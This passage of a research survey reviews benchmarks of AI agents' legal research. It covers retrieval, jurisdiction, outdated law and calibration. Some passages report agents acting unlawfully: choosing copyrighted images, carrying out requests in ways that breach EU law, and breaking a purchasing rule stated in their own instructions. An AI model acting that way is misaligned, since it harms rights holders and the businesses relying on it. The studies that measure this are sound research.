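|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.8% | 65% | $8.74 | 52 min |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 55.3% | 61% | $0.59 | 5 min |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 65% | $6.76 | 31 min |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.3% | 68% | $23.06 | 57 min |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.8% | 44% | $2.82 | 12 min |

The top four models are within one question of each other (116 right against 115), so their order means little. Claude Opus 4.8 was the best of the 13 models in the paper, which were all released between February and June 2026. The leading score has therefore risen 12 points in a few months. But newer models don't always do better. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.4%, slightly below GPT-5.5.

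An agent can fail a question without missing a rule or reaching the wrong conclusion. A model with an independent 94% chance of meeting each checklist item would pass only about 56% of questions with checklists of average length. Across the 13 models in the paper, 41% of failed answers missed at least one item of the highest weight, which attorneys used for the central legal conclusion. Most of the other failed answers missed only lower-weight items, though these often included a specific statute or rule.

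One public sample question is whether a Virginia haulage company can stop paying for two refrigerated trailers that broke down after it leased them. It can't, because Virginia's commercial code requires a business that accepts goods under this type of lease to keep paying. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight authorities, all of which checked out, but failed because it missed one of the 12 required items. Kimi K2.6 gave the correct answer and met all 12 items, but failed because it cited nothing.

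Vals AI does not publish how many failures involve a missing authority, so the best model's 44% failure rate is closer to an upper limit on how often it omits a rule on the checklist than to an estimate. The rate does not count omissions of rules that the attorneys also overlooked.

Questions about regulations were easier than average. Pooled across models, agents passed 38% of them, compared with 26% of questions about statutes. Vals AI suggests that questions about statutes need more reasoning once the agent has found the text. Agents did worst, passing 21%, on questions that required them to combine several authorities, for example by comparing states or working out how different laws interact. The battery sale also requires combining several authorities.

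Search tools raised Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate on the full set of questions from 8.7% to 42.9%. But models that searched more did not do better, so a long search is poor evidence that an agent has found everything. Kimi K2.6 made 112 tool calls per question and passed only 15.5%, while Claude Opus 4.8 made about 29 calls per question.

### Following chains of cross-references

Answering a regulatory question often takes several documents. A Korean statute on research funding, for instance, may impose a duty "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree". The decree sets the conditions, and a ministry notice gives the amounts. A researcher who asks whether a grant can pay for some equipment may need all three, and the notice may share no distinctive words with the statute.

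*Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) introduces RegOps-Bench, a regulatory question-answering benchmark with 231 questions on 12 Korean documents. The documents contain 718 articles and range from statutes down to a practical manual. The questions are based on 56 official FAQs, which a language model expanded into more varied and difficult questions.

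Their own system, RefWalk, works as follows:

1. A program scans the documents for standard legal phrases and records which articles cite, delegate to or fill in the details of which others.
2. A language model reduces the question to its topic and conditions, such as who is asking and how much money is involved.
3. A search program fetches 50 candidate articles, and RefWalk adds articles that are one link away from the leading candidates.
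4. A ranking model scores the candidates against three versions of the question: the original wording, the topic and conditions alone, and both together. Each article keeps its best rank, so it stays near the top even if only one version of the question matches it well.
5. The answering model has to write each claim under the article that supports it.

The table compares RefWalk with a standard search by meaning, counting only the top ten results of each.

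| Type of question | Number | Recall, standard search | Recall, RefWalk | All articles found, standard search | All articles found, RefWalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article | 48 | 87% | 91% | 85% | 90% |
| Two or more articles, or a condition | 81 | 64% | 73% | 48% | 59% |
| Several documents, or at least four articles | 45 | 35% | 44% | 13% | 20% |
| A condition plus several documents, a sanction or similar | 57 | 35% | 43% | 5% | 11% |

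Overall, RefWalk had a recall of 64% and found every listed article for 46% of the questions. Following links clearly helps, but RefWalk found every listed article for only six of the 57 hardest questions. This may be partly because it follows only one link from each starting article, so it can miss articles at the end of a longer chain.

These figures probably understate what current search agents can do. RefWalk retrieves only once, while an agent can keep following references from one document to the next. The search and ranking models also had only 0.6 billion parameters each. Nobody seems to have run a leading search agent on RegOps-Bench.

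The answer key has weaknesses too. Ju and Lee produced it with fixed rules, one of which adds the same article on prior approval to every question about exceptions. A practitioner may therefore not need some of the "missed" articles. They also built the key by following some of the same citation links that RefWalk follows, which gives RefWalk an advantage. The agency that published the FAQs administered the grants that supported the study, although it has no obvious stake in which method performs best.

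Some regulations are easier to search. On 100 questions drawn from HIPAA, the US health privacy rules, every method that Ju and Lee tried had a recall of at least 90%, which they attribute to the rules' flatter structure. Much of the US Code of Federal Regulations may be closer to the Korean case. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) uses the code as a difficult test for search programs because its rules are nested up to seven levels deep and contain many cross-references, but the test has only 20 questions.

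Ju and Lee prioritize precision over recall because, they argue, a false citation creates serious risk while a missed one only leaves an answer incomplete. RefWalk's last step reflects this priority. With a 35-billion-parameter model, it raised citation precision from 57% to 68% but lowered recall from 56% to 54%. This tradeoff may be wrong for an agent that is about to act.

### Tests on a single law or rulebook

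Search agents can answer questions about the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, with high accuracy. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) wrote 110 questions about the Act and tested three general systems and five specialist ones. GPT-5.5 with ordinary web search cited 99% of the expected articles and annexes, or 90% when it also had to name the right paragraph. It included every required point in 89% of its answers. On that last measure, the best specialist product, from Ansvar AI, scored 90%, and the weakest system tested scored 63%.

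The omissions are more informative than the averages. One question was about when a company may use sensitive personal data to check a high-risk AI system for bias. The systems found the right article of the AI Act, but in 36 of 48 gradings the answer failed to mention that the company must also comply with data protection law. Another question concerned a contractor that adapts an AI system to run a region's gas supply. Most answers left out some of the contractor's duties, such as those it has as a user of the system rather than as its provider.

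A few of the recorded failures look like errors in the answer key. For a question about AI systems that interact directly with people, the key required a citation of Article 50(4), which is about deepfakes and AI-generated text, and none of the eight systems cited it. The key also required a flat "no" to two questions. Most systems answered "not necessarily", which seems defensible because the exemption has an exception. The company regenold, with which all three authors are affiliated, paid for the challenge. Only five of about 50 invited organisations took part, so the entrants may not be typical of the market.

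Search is harder in a large rulebook that repeats itself. In *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) tested search programs on the financial rules of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, which contain 13,705 passages in 40 documents. Provisions in different chapters often use almost the same words but apply to different firms or have different exemptions. The researchers' own program found 77% of the relevant passages in its top ten results, compared with 68% for the keyword search method BM25.

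The usual automatic score for answers on this benchmark barely reflects such misses. When Deußer and colleagues gave a model no passages, it scored within 0.011 of the full system, even though its answers cited nothing and misstated obligations. A high score is therefore not evidence that a system found the rules.

A system can also find a real rule that applies to somebody else. *Automated Call for Action* (Jurkevicius and Hsu, 2026) matched 74 pollution incidents at two neighbouring Dutch coke plants with 42 permit conditions. With ordinary search, 58% of the reports cited a condition that applied only to the other plant. Labelling each condition by plant and ranking the results accordingly cut this to zero. The researchers, from the University of Amsterdam, worked independently of the plants' owner and the regulator. They had no list of the conditions inspectors would have cited, so they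 could not measure recall.

An agent could make the same mistake with two towns' sign ordinances. The Dutch fix was simple because there were only two plants and someone checked the labels by hand.

### Errors that remain when the model has the right text

Researchers can separate failures of search from failures of reading by giving a model the correct provisions and seeing how many errors disappear. Ju and Lee did this with the 35-billion-parameter model, scoring the statements in its answers against those in the reference answers. The F1 was 38% with ordinary search results and rose to just 44% when the model received only the correct articles.

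Some of the remaining gap may come from strict grading, since a true statement that is missing from the reference answer lowers the score. But the model also left out rules it had been given. Its citations in this test had 100% precision and an F1 of 83%, which implies that it cited only about 71–83% of the articles it received. Perfect search would not have prevented these omissions. The eviction law benchmark gave a similar result.

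Exceptions are easy to leave out at this stage. In *PRIME* (2026), a language model read the US regulation on reporting clinical trial results (42 CFR Part 11) and wrote a program to decide which trials had to report and by when. The program left out the extensions that companies can get by filing a certification. On 1,999 registered trials, it produced 70 unsupported conclusions, 55 of which involved such a certification. The model, Qwen2.5-32B, is old, and a current one might well have included the extensions. Still, a mistake in a stored rule is worse than a mistake in one answer, because an agent that relies on the rule will repeat the mistake in every case the exception covers.

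Systems can also misread the facts, even when they don't have to find the rule. In *CTRAG*, Roman, Rafferty and Devereux (2026) turned regulatory requirements into 240 questions and had a system check them against 45 company documents. It had a recall of 85% and an F1 of 78%. The lead author works for Toshiba, and the team deployed the system at one of the Big Four accounting firms, so an outside test would be useful.

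A model may also read a rule correctly and then break it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) put an environmental purchasing regulation in the agents' instructions and made the certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. Under identical conditions, compliance rates differed between models by as much as 46 percentage points. The agents did not have to search for the rule, so better legal research would not fix these failures.

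### Whether agents notice a rule that nobody mentions

Nearly all of these tests make it clear that there is a legal question. The haulage company asks if it can stop paying, the EU questions usually mention the AI Act, and LaborBench covers only unemployment insurance. *PLawBench* (2026) comes somewhat closer to testing whether a model notices a legal issue unprompted. Its simulated clients leave out important facts, and the model has to spot the legal risk and ask about them. But these clients have still come for legal advice, which an agent's users usually haven't.

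*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested agents on ordinary commercial tasks. An agent had to choose an image from a folder of 200 for a web page, a T-shirt or an investor pitch. Half the images were in the public domain and half were copyrighted, and the two kinds looked alike. The agent could tell them apart by opening a file that listed each image's copyright status. In the basic version, the instructions did not mention copyright.

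Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 11 models, chose a copyrighted image in about 38% of these runs. The worst did so in about 50%, the rate expected from picking at random. An agent that chose lawfully in about a quarter of the runs and at random in the rest would get about the same result as Claude.

The models mostly respected copyright when a prompt drew attention to it. Claude's violation rate fell to about 11% when the instructions said to respect copyright, and to about 20% when a user in a hurry told the agent not to worry about licences. Hui and colleagues suggest that even a dismissive mention of licences may prompt a model to consider them. In about 45 of the 100 violations they examined, the agent never opened the copyright information. In about 25 others, it opened the information but then assumed that the user had permission or lost track of which images were restricted.

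Access to web search raised the violation rate in several of the tests without a copyright reminder, possibly because it distracted agents from the files they already had. People without legal training chose a copyrighted image 36% of the time when nobody mentioned copyright, about as often as the best models, but almost never did so after a reminder.

An earlier test, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues' *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), covers more areas of law but is less reliable. It gave agents at fictional European organisations harmless-sounding requests that they could carry out either lawfully or unlawfully, in areas such as data protection, competition and consumer law. The best of seven models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in 55% of runs. Adding the relevant legal text and an instruction to comply made little difference.

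This seems to conflict with the large effect of reminders in *Copyright-Bench*. One explanation is that an agent can tell from a copyright notice alone whether a use is allowed, but has to work out how an article of EU law applies to the request. The European result is also imprecise because Lichkovski and colleagues had to discard runs in which models did not use the necessary tool, which left only about 30% of runs in the worst category.

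The models in both tests are about a year old or more, and newer ones may check the law more often. But copyright is among the best-known legal constraints on business, and an agent that overlooks it seems likely to overlook § 20-610 too. The reminder in *Copyright-Bench* also named the relevant area of law. A shop owner who knew to mention battery certification would already know much of what the agent was supposed to find. Neither study tested a general instruction to look for applicable law before acting, which is the only kind an owner could give without knowing the rules.

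## Tests on foreign, non-English and amended law

How accurately a model describes the law depends heavily on the jurisdiction and apparently less on the language of the question. In late 2024, leading models misdescribed the law more often for Sydney than for Los Angeles, although people in both cities ask in English. By November 2026, the best models could answer difficult questions about Thai law, but even with search they missed at least 12% of the statute sections that Thai courts had relied on. Models also often apply the wrong version of an amended law, and checking section numbers doesn't reveal the error.

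### The same 100 problems in three cities

Jurisdictions divide up their laws differently, which makes it hard to compare a model's accuracy from one to another. California, for example, puts most of its family law in one code, while England has several separate acts. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) got around this by using the same problems for every jurisdiction. They took 100 posts from a legal advice forum on Reddit, 25 each on housing, employment, family matters, and crime or traffic. They rewrote each post as a short question that could arise anywhere, such as how long a landlord can keep a tenant's deposit.

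They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro every question for Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The models were current in late 2024 and answered without search. All three cities use English, so the comparison separates the effect of jurisdiction from that of language.

Each model had to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarise it. Two lawyers looked up the provisions and compared them with the summaries. They labelled a summary accurate if it was right in all essential respects, a minor hallucination if it was right in most respects (for instance, if the model cited a neighbouring subsection), and a major hallucination if it was worse than that. They used a fourth label when a model answered that no written law applied.

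| | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 46% | 35% | 29% |
| Minor hallucination | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Major hallucination | 24% | 37% | 46% |
| "No written law applies" | 9% | 10% | 10% |

All three models did best on Los Angeles. Only 0.5% of the answers named a law that didn't exist. The other errors were citations of nonexistent sections of real laws, or wrong summaries of real sections.

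Curran and colleagues suggest that models know Californian law better because people write about it more. The Sydney results support this. When models cited the Fair Work Act, which applies throughout Australia, 39% of the answers contained a hallucination. When they cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in the state of New South Wales, all 32 answers contained one. The London results fit this explanation less well, since more people live under English law than under Californian law. The choice of problems may also have favoured Los Angeles, because many of the posts probably came from Americans. The researchers had to remove terms such as "DMV", the American name for a vehicle licensing office.

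The hallucination rates do not count some omissions. Gemini's overall rate was 53%, about the same as the other models' rates. But in 75 of 300 cases, Gemini answered that no written law applied, compared with ten for GPT-4o and one for Claude. The other models nearly always cited a law for the same problems, so most of the 75 were probably omissions. When Gemini cited a law, 71% of its answers contained a hallucination, compared with 54% for GPT-4o and 56% for Claude.

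Current models would do much better on these questions, so the rates are out of date. The gap between a national act and a state one is more likely to persist, because it matches what researchers have found about rare facts in general. New South Wales has about eight million people, and the models may well have known even less about the law of smaller places.

### Changing the language but not the law

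*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* asked three free-to-use models, including GPT-OSS-120B, the same questions about the same laws in Arabic and English. When asked which article governs a subject, the models named the right one 94–100% of the time for the GDPR, but only 7–40% of the time for the Saudi data protection law.

Asking in Arabic or English made little difference to accuracy. Across both laws and all question types, GPT-OSS-120B was right 64% of the time in Arabic and 55% in English, while the other two models did slightly better in English. Because of free usage limits, the test collected only 372 of the 720 planned answers, so a modest effect of language could have gone undetected.

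Like the Korean statutes in RegOps-Bench, the Saudi law also leaves some deadlines to separate regulations, including the 72-hour limit for reporting a data breach. The test asked which article of the law sets such deadlines. The correct answer was that none does, but models named an article in six of nine answers. When asked about an article that Saudi Arabia had repealed, models described its contents in two of four answers. These samples are tiny, but an agent could easily make both mistakes, since the rule it needs may be in a regulation or may no longer exist.

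Other comparisons between languages are harder to interpret. In *LEXam* (2025), Gemini answered 75% of four-option exam questions correctly in English and 65% in German. The two sets apparently come from different exams, so the German questions may cover harder subjects or less familiar law. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) found that models answered more consistently in English but were sometimes more accurate in other languages.

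Language matters more when the user doesn't name a country. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) tested seven models on questions about subjects such as taxes and employment rights without saying where the user was. When the models were told to give a single answer, about three quarters of their responses to English questions were based on American rules. An English speaker who runs a bicycle shop in Berlin could therefore get an accurate description of American law instead of German law. This error is fairly easy to prevent when an agent ships goods, because it has the sender's and recipient's addresses and can include them in its legal questions.

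### Thai law with and without search

NitiBench+ is the most informative recent test outside the United States. Akarajaradwong and colleagues built it from decisions of Thailand's Supreme Court, Constitutional Court and Supreme Administrative Court. It has 1,670 cases in 17 areas of law, including tax, labour, licensing and government contracts. Each case includes the facts, the date of the decision and one or more questions about how the law applies. The reference answers consist of the court's conclusions, its reasons and the statute sections it relied on.

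The main score runs from 0 to 10 and follows the marking rules of the Thai bar exam. An answer with the wrong conclusion can get at most 4, and a score of 7 or 8 means the conclusion is right and the reasoning is good. Three language models grade each answer, and the researchers use the middle score. They also compare the sections that the tested model cites with those the court relied on.

They tested 33 models in three settings on 500 of the cases, which they keep private. In the first setting, a model answers from memory. In the second, it can search a collection of Thai statutes any number of times, and sees the text in force on the date of the decision. In the third, it receives the sections the court relied on, so it only has to apply them. The table gives results for some of the models as of 13 November 2026. The last two columns refer to the setting with search.

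| | From memory | With search | Court's sections supplied | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 6.64 | 7.68 | 7.62 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.19 | 7.55 | 7.89 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.90 | 7.28 | 7.69 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.49 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
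| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 3.66 | 4.57 | 5.16 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-8B (open-weight) | 1.17 | 0.96 | 2.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher from memory than any open-weight model did with search. This is surprisingly good for a legal system that people mostly discuss in Thai, and suggests that the best models have now learned a great deal of foreign statute law. Some of the score may come from memorized cases, since the original decisions could still be in a model's training text even though the questions were kept private.

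Answering from memory, the 13 proprietary models scored between 2.91 and 7.40, and the 20 open-weight models between 0.95 and 3.92. Search narrowed the gap for some open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 2.6 points, which put it ahead of six proprietary models, and it did as well with search as when it received the court's sections. It cost about two cents per case, compared with $1.16 for Claude Fable 5.1. The results probably understate what the best open models can do, because most of the open-weight models tested were small and DeepSeek V4 Pro was not among them.

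Six open-weight models did slightly worse with a search tool than without one, and four of them never used it. One of the four was OpenThai 2.0 Legal, which its developers had trained further on Thai legal text. Its base model made about three searches per case. Judging by the scores from memory, the extra training also added almost no knowledge of the law. A company choosing a model for a legal agent should therefore check that it uses the search tool, even if its developers advertise it as a legal specialist.

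### Missed sections and extra sections

With search, all 13 proprietary models fabricated almost no sections, and the best of them fabricated almost none even from memory. But with search, all 13 still left out between 12% and 31% of the sections that the court had relied on (recall of 0.69 to 0.88), even though those sections were in the collection they were searching.

The precision figures look much worse, but they are harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5.1's precision of 0.39 means the court had not relied on about six in ten of the sections the model cited. Many of those sections may still have applied. A court writes about the points the parties dispute, and it can leave out a rule everybody accepts or a second ground that would lead to the same result. If New York City took the bicycle shop to court over an uncertified battery, the court would cite § 20-610 but would have no reason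 to mention § 495-d, the state rule on manuals, though that rule would apply to the same sale.

There is some evidence that the extra sections were mostly relevant. Akarajaradwong and colleagues looked at answers that cited all of the court's sections plus an even larger number of others. These answers scored above the model's average, and 78% of their extra sections came from an act that the court had also used. But nobody checked how many of the extra sections governed the facts, so the true precision is unknown.

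The same gap in the reference answers affects recall. The court's list omits some applicable rules, so a model could have a recall of 1.00 and still miss a rule that nobody disputed but that an agent has to comply with.

The test also covers statutes much better than regulations. Since 2002, Thailand's parliament has published 1,031 acts, while the government has issued 3,299 royal decrees and 4,440 ministerial regulations. The citation scores exclude any instrument a court relied on that was outside the statute collection, such as a ministerial notification. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would find the more obscure rules.

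### What outdated text does to an answer

Thai courts usually apply the law as it stood at an earlier date, so Akarajaradwong and colleagues could also measure the effect of giving a model the wrong version. They gave 13 open-weight models the right sections for all 1,670 cases, once as in force at the time of the decision and once as in force in September 2026. The second prompt had no text for sections that had since been repealed.

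| What had happened to the law since the decision | Cases | Points lost with the current text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 487 | 0.01 |
| Only the wording changed | 331 | 0.00 |
| The rule changed | 428 | 0.45 |
| Parliament repealed it | 424 | 0.79 |

An outdated text therefore does harm only if the amendment changed the rule needed to answer the question. One section used to divide property after a divorce equally between "the man and the woman" and now divides it equally between the spouses, so a model gets the same answer from either version.

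One model did change its answer when given an amended statute. The test used a 2014 Supreme Court case in which a woman with social security savings died without a spouse, children or living parents, and her sister claimed the money. The court rejected the claim because the statute didn't list siblings among the heirs. An amendment added them the following year. The model agreed with the court when given the old text, but awarded the sister the money when given the new text.

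A short amendment can have a large effect. An amendment to Thailand's Bankruptcy Act only replaced the words "the two preceding sections" with "Section 115", but this removed the protection that good-faith buyers had under section 114. A program that alerts an agent's owner only to large changes in a legal text would miss an amendment like this.

The average losses are modest on a ten-point scale, partly because the models weren't very good to begin with. Muse Glimmer 30B, the strongest of the 13, lost 1.35 points on repealed law. The researchers suggest that stronger models lose more because they rely more closely on the text they receive. The experiment didn't include the leading proprietary models. Most of the loss was in the reasoning, and the share of answers that reached the court's conclusion fell by less than five percentage points even on repealed law.

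Checking citations would not have caught the problem. When the rule had changed, the F1 of the cited sections fell by only 0.04, because an amended section usually keeps its number.

Few tests can detect this kind of error. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found that only nine fully recorded which version of a statute each answer relies on. Their list includes a German and a Chinese benchmark that grade models on which version they use, so their conclusion that none of the 53 does this seems too strong.

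Answer keys also go out of date. In the Thai researchers' earlier benchmark, 2.3% of the citations to the Civil and Commercial Code no longer matched the current text after two years. The share would probably be higher in areas that change every year, such as tax. A legal database that nobody had updated in that time would have had the same problem.

### The opposite risk for an agent acting now

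The Thai experiment tests models on old disputes, where applying the current text would be a mistake. An agent about to sell a battery needs the current text and risks using an outdated one, because its model may have learned a rule that has since changed or its database may contain an old copy.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models on 115 German-law questions whose answers depend on amendments that took effect after the models' training data ended. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. Until the end of 2024, the objection needed a handwritten signature, but since January 2025 an email has been enough. A model that applies the old rule would classify the objection as invalid.

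The paper tested ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 from memory, with web search, and with a database of German statutes. In the database tests, a program read the date in the question and excluded every text that wasn't in force on that date. Two ways of choosing sections from the remaining texts did about equally well. A language model graded the answers. The table gives the share of answers that got full marks for the conclusion and for using the right version of the law.

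| | ChatGPT-5.1, conclusion | ChatGPT-5.1, version | Claude Sonnet 3.7, conclusion | Claude Sonnet 3.7, version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 40% | 14% | 24% | 5% |
| Web search | 47% | 17% | 63% | 56% |
| Database filtered by date | 83% | 73–75% | 83–87% | 70–71% |

Web search helped ChatGPT-5.1 surprisingly little. The models could choose whether to search, so ChatGPT-5.1 may often have relied on its memory. It may also have found outdated pages. The models seldom expressed uncertainty. The instructions allowed them to reply that they lacked enough information, but without web search, Claude did so 22 times and ChatGPT-5.1 never did.

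These rates don't show how often a model's answers would be out of date in ordinary use, because every question depended on a recent amendment, unlike most questions about the law. Both models are now old, but newer ones have the same limitation with more recent amendments.

In a study of Chinese law, models strongly favoured the newer law, whereas the models in the German test kept to the older one. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used court judgments from the years after China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. Courts still apply the older statutes to many earlier events. The study gave nine models the facts and the claims and asked which provisions applied. A provision counted as correct only if the model also chose the right version. All nine models scored above 0.70 when the new code applied and below 0.25 when the older law did.

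The likely explanation is that models favour the version covered most in their training text. The Civil Code was a famous reform that took effect years before these models came out, so that text probably discussed it at length. The German amendments were too recent to appear in it. If this is right, an agent's memory is least reliable just after a rule changes, and it may stay unreliable for longer when few people write about the change, as with a new fee in a small town's code.

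In the Chinese test, the same models could tell whether a provision they were shown came from the new code or an older statute at least 88% of the time, so lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem. Simple hints about how the law applies over time raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the older cases from about 0.14 to about 0.50, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's score only from about 0.02 to between 0.10 and 0.15. Telling an agent to check which version applies may therefore help, but it isn't enough.

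Some agents need old law, for example to correct a tax return from an earlier year. France's standard rate of corporate income tax was 33⅓% in 2018 and has been 25% since 2022, and both rates appear under the same article number. For *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) collected every version of the French tax code's articles, an average of almost six per article. They tested eleven models on 209 questions about the amounts that applied on particular dates. The models got 2.7% right when they could search only the current text, and 98.3% when they had all the versions and a search program that took account of the date.

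The first figure means little, because the researchers kept only questions that every model had failed from memory and dropped almost all those that could be answered from the current text. The second is more useful because it suggests that choosing the right version is largely solved once the database records when each text was in force. But 84% of the questions gave the article number, which made the task easier than the one an agent faces.

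The dates also keep an agent from applying a rule too early. The French collection includes texts that take effect as late as 2031, and a search that ignored dates could return one of them as current law. An agent acting now can use today's date, but it may have trouble finding a reliable set of dated texts. France publishes an official one. For Germany, Prior and colleagues had to use a privately run website because the government offers no historical collection that a program can read.

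## Experiments on confidence and declining to answer

An agent that sometimes misses or misreads a rule does much less harm if it can tell when this is likely and ask a person first. Models' confidence partly predicts which of their legal answers are wrong. But in a test from October 2026, seven of ten models usually picked a wrong authority when the right one was missing. Noticing that a search has missed a rule is probably harder, and researchers don't seem to have tested directly whether an agent can do it.

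### How researchers measure confidence

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For instance, it should be right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a tool answers 100 questions about local law. On 60 of them its confidence is 90%, and it gets 48 right (80%). On the other 40 its confidence is 60%, and it gets 22 right (55%). The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is:

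0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.08

To be useful, confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, as well as having a low calibration error. This tool gets 70 of the 100 questions right, so it could report 70% confidence in every answer and have no calibration error, but nobody would know which answers to check.

Abstaining means declining to answer or reporting that the search found no authority. If this tool abstained whenever its confidence was below 70%, it would give 12 wrong answers instead of 30, but it would also withhold 22 correct ones.

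Dahl and colleagues extracted a confidence score for each answer in their tests on federal court cases. The expected calibration error was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2, and all four models were overconfident. GPT-4 was the most accurate but only the third best calibrated. PaLM 2 gave false answers to 72% of the questions, so its low calibration error mostly reflects low confidence. Calibration was worse for harder questions and lower courts, where the models were also least accurate. These models are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

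### Answers that repeat

Asking the same question several times is another way to estimate confidence. Curran and colleagues compared legal answers for Los Angeles, London and Sydney by asking each model each question ten times and grading the most common response. They also recorded how many of the ten responses matched it word for word. Responses that recurred more often were less likely to contain hallucinations, with a rank correlation of −0.89 for all hallucinations and −0.94 for major ones (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship).

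The correlation appears to use average hallucination rates at each level of repetition, from one match to ten. Averaging smooths out most of the variation between individual answers, so repetition is a less reliable guide to whether to trust a single answer than the correlation suggests. The correlation was also weaker for GPT-4o, at −0.60, and not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

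Repeating a question probably does little to reveal rules that a model omits. If a model has never learned about § 20-610, New York City's battery rule, all ten of its answers will leave the rule out, and their agreement will look like confidence. Repetition could help if the model has partly learned the rule and includes it in one or two answers. An agent should therefore look up every rule in any of the ten answers, instead of keeping only the most common answer.

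### When the right authority is missing

Demir tested whether models notice when none of the holdings they are offered is correct. The test uses 5,314 multiple-choice questions from CaseHOLD, a larger dataset built from US court opinions. Each question gives a passage that cites a case, with the description of that case's holding removed, and the model has to pick the correct holding from five options. Demir replaced the correct holding in 1,670 of the questions with a similarly worded one from another case, and added a sixth option, "none of these", to every question.

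Six of the models were ordinary generative models, which write their answers as text. The other four were decision models, a type that the company TypeSafe introduced in September 2026 with Jev. A decision model is built on a language model but returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The user can then set how high the probability of "none of these" must be before the system abstains. The table gives results for eight of the ten models.

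| | Type | Correct, original test | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 78% | 30% | 26% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 85% | 41% | 10% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 88% | 57% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72% | 61% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 88% | 38% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 78% | 67% | 3% |
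| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 75% | 81% | 3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Generative | 67% | 86% | 2% |

Accuracy on the original test poorly predicted whether a model would decline to answer when no holding was correct. Perplexity's pplx-decider matched Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy on that test at about 1/55 of the cost, but was much more likely to pick a holding when none was correct. Jev made this mistake least often, but it also declined to answer a quarter of the questions that did have a correct answer.

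Decision models are not inherently better at detecting when the correct answer is missing. When Demir set pplx-decider's threshold so that it wrongly abstained as often as Gemini, it detected 58% of the questions with no correct holding, compared with 62% for Gemini. The main advantages of decision models are an adjustable threshold and a cost low enough to check every answer.

Demir also tried accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agreed with it. On 3,720 of the questions, this cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4%. Needless reviews, in which a person has to check a question although the correct holding was there, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Per 1,000 questions, that is 90 fewer wrong citations and 97 more needless reviews, so the second check is worthwhile if a wrong citation is at least 1.1 times as bad as a needless review. People would also review questions where the holding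 really was missing, so the total workload is larger than 12.7%. By these figures, the pair would flag at least a third of all questions.

If a wrong citation is ten times as bad as a needless review, the best policy for most pairs of models is to send more than half of the questions to a person, which reduces wrong citations to about 2% or less. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of how much worse a wrong citation actually is.

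Asking a model for its confidence worked badly. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna picked a holding for 60% of the questions that had no correct one, and its stated confidence in these wrong answers averaged 91%. Rejecting answers below 90% confidence did remove many of the errors, but finding a threshold that works requires questions with known answers.

These results may not carry over to regulatory research. The test covers only US case law, and the models chose from a short list instead of searching. Most of the generative models were small or cheap, and every one with a reasoning setting ran at the lowest level above none, so leading models with more reasoning might do much better. The right holding was also missing from 31% of the questions, a share that Demir chose. A threshold that works well at that share could be too cautious or too lax in ordinary use.

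### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because the usual tests reward it. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit. Legal Research Bench creates the same incentive, since an answer passes only if it meets every item on the checklist.

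They propose that test instructions state a confidence level, t, below which a model should abstain, and that each wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. If t is 0.9, the penalty is nine points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average, so the model should abstain. An answer with a 95% chance scores 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average, so the model should give it.

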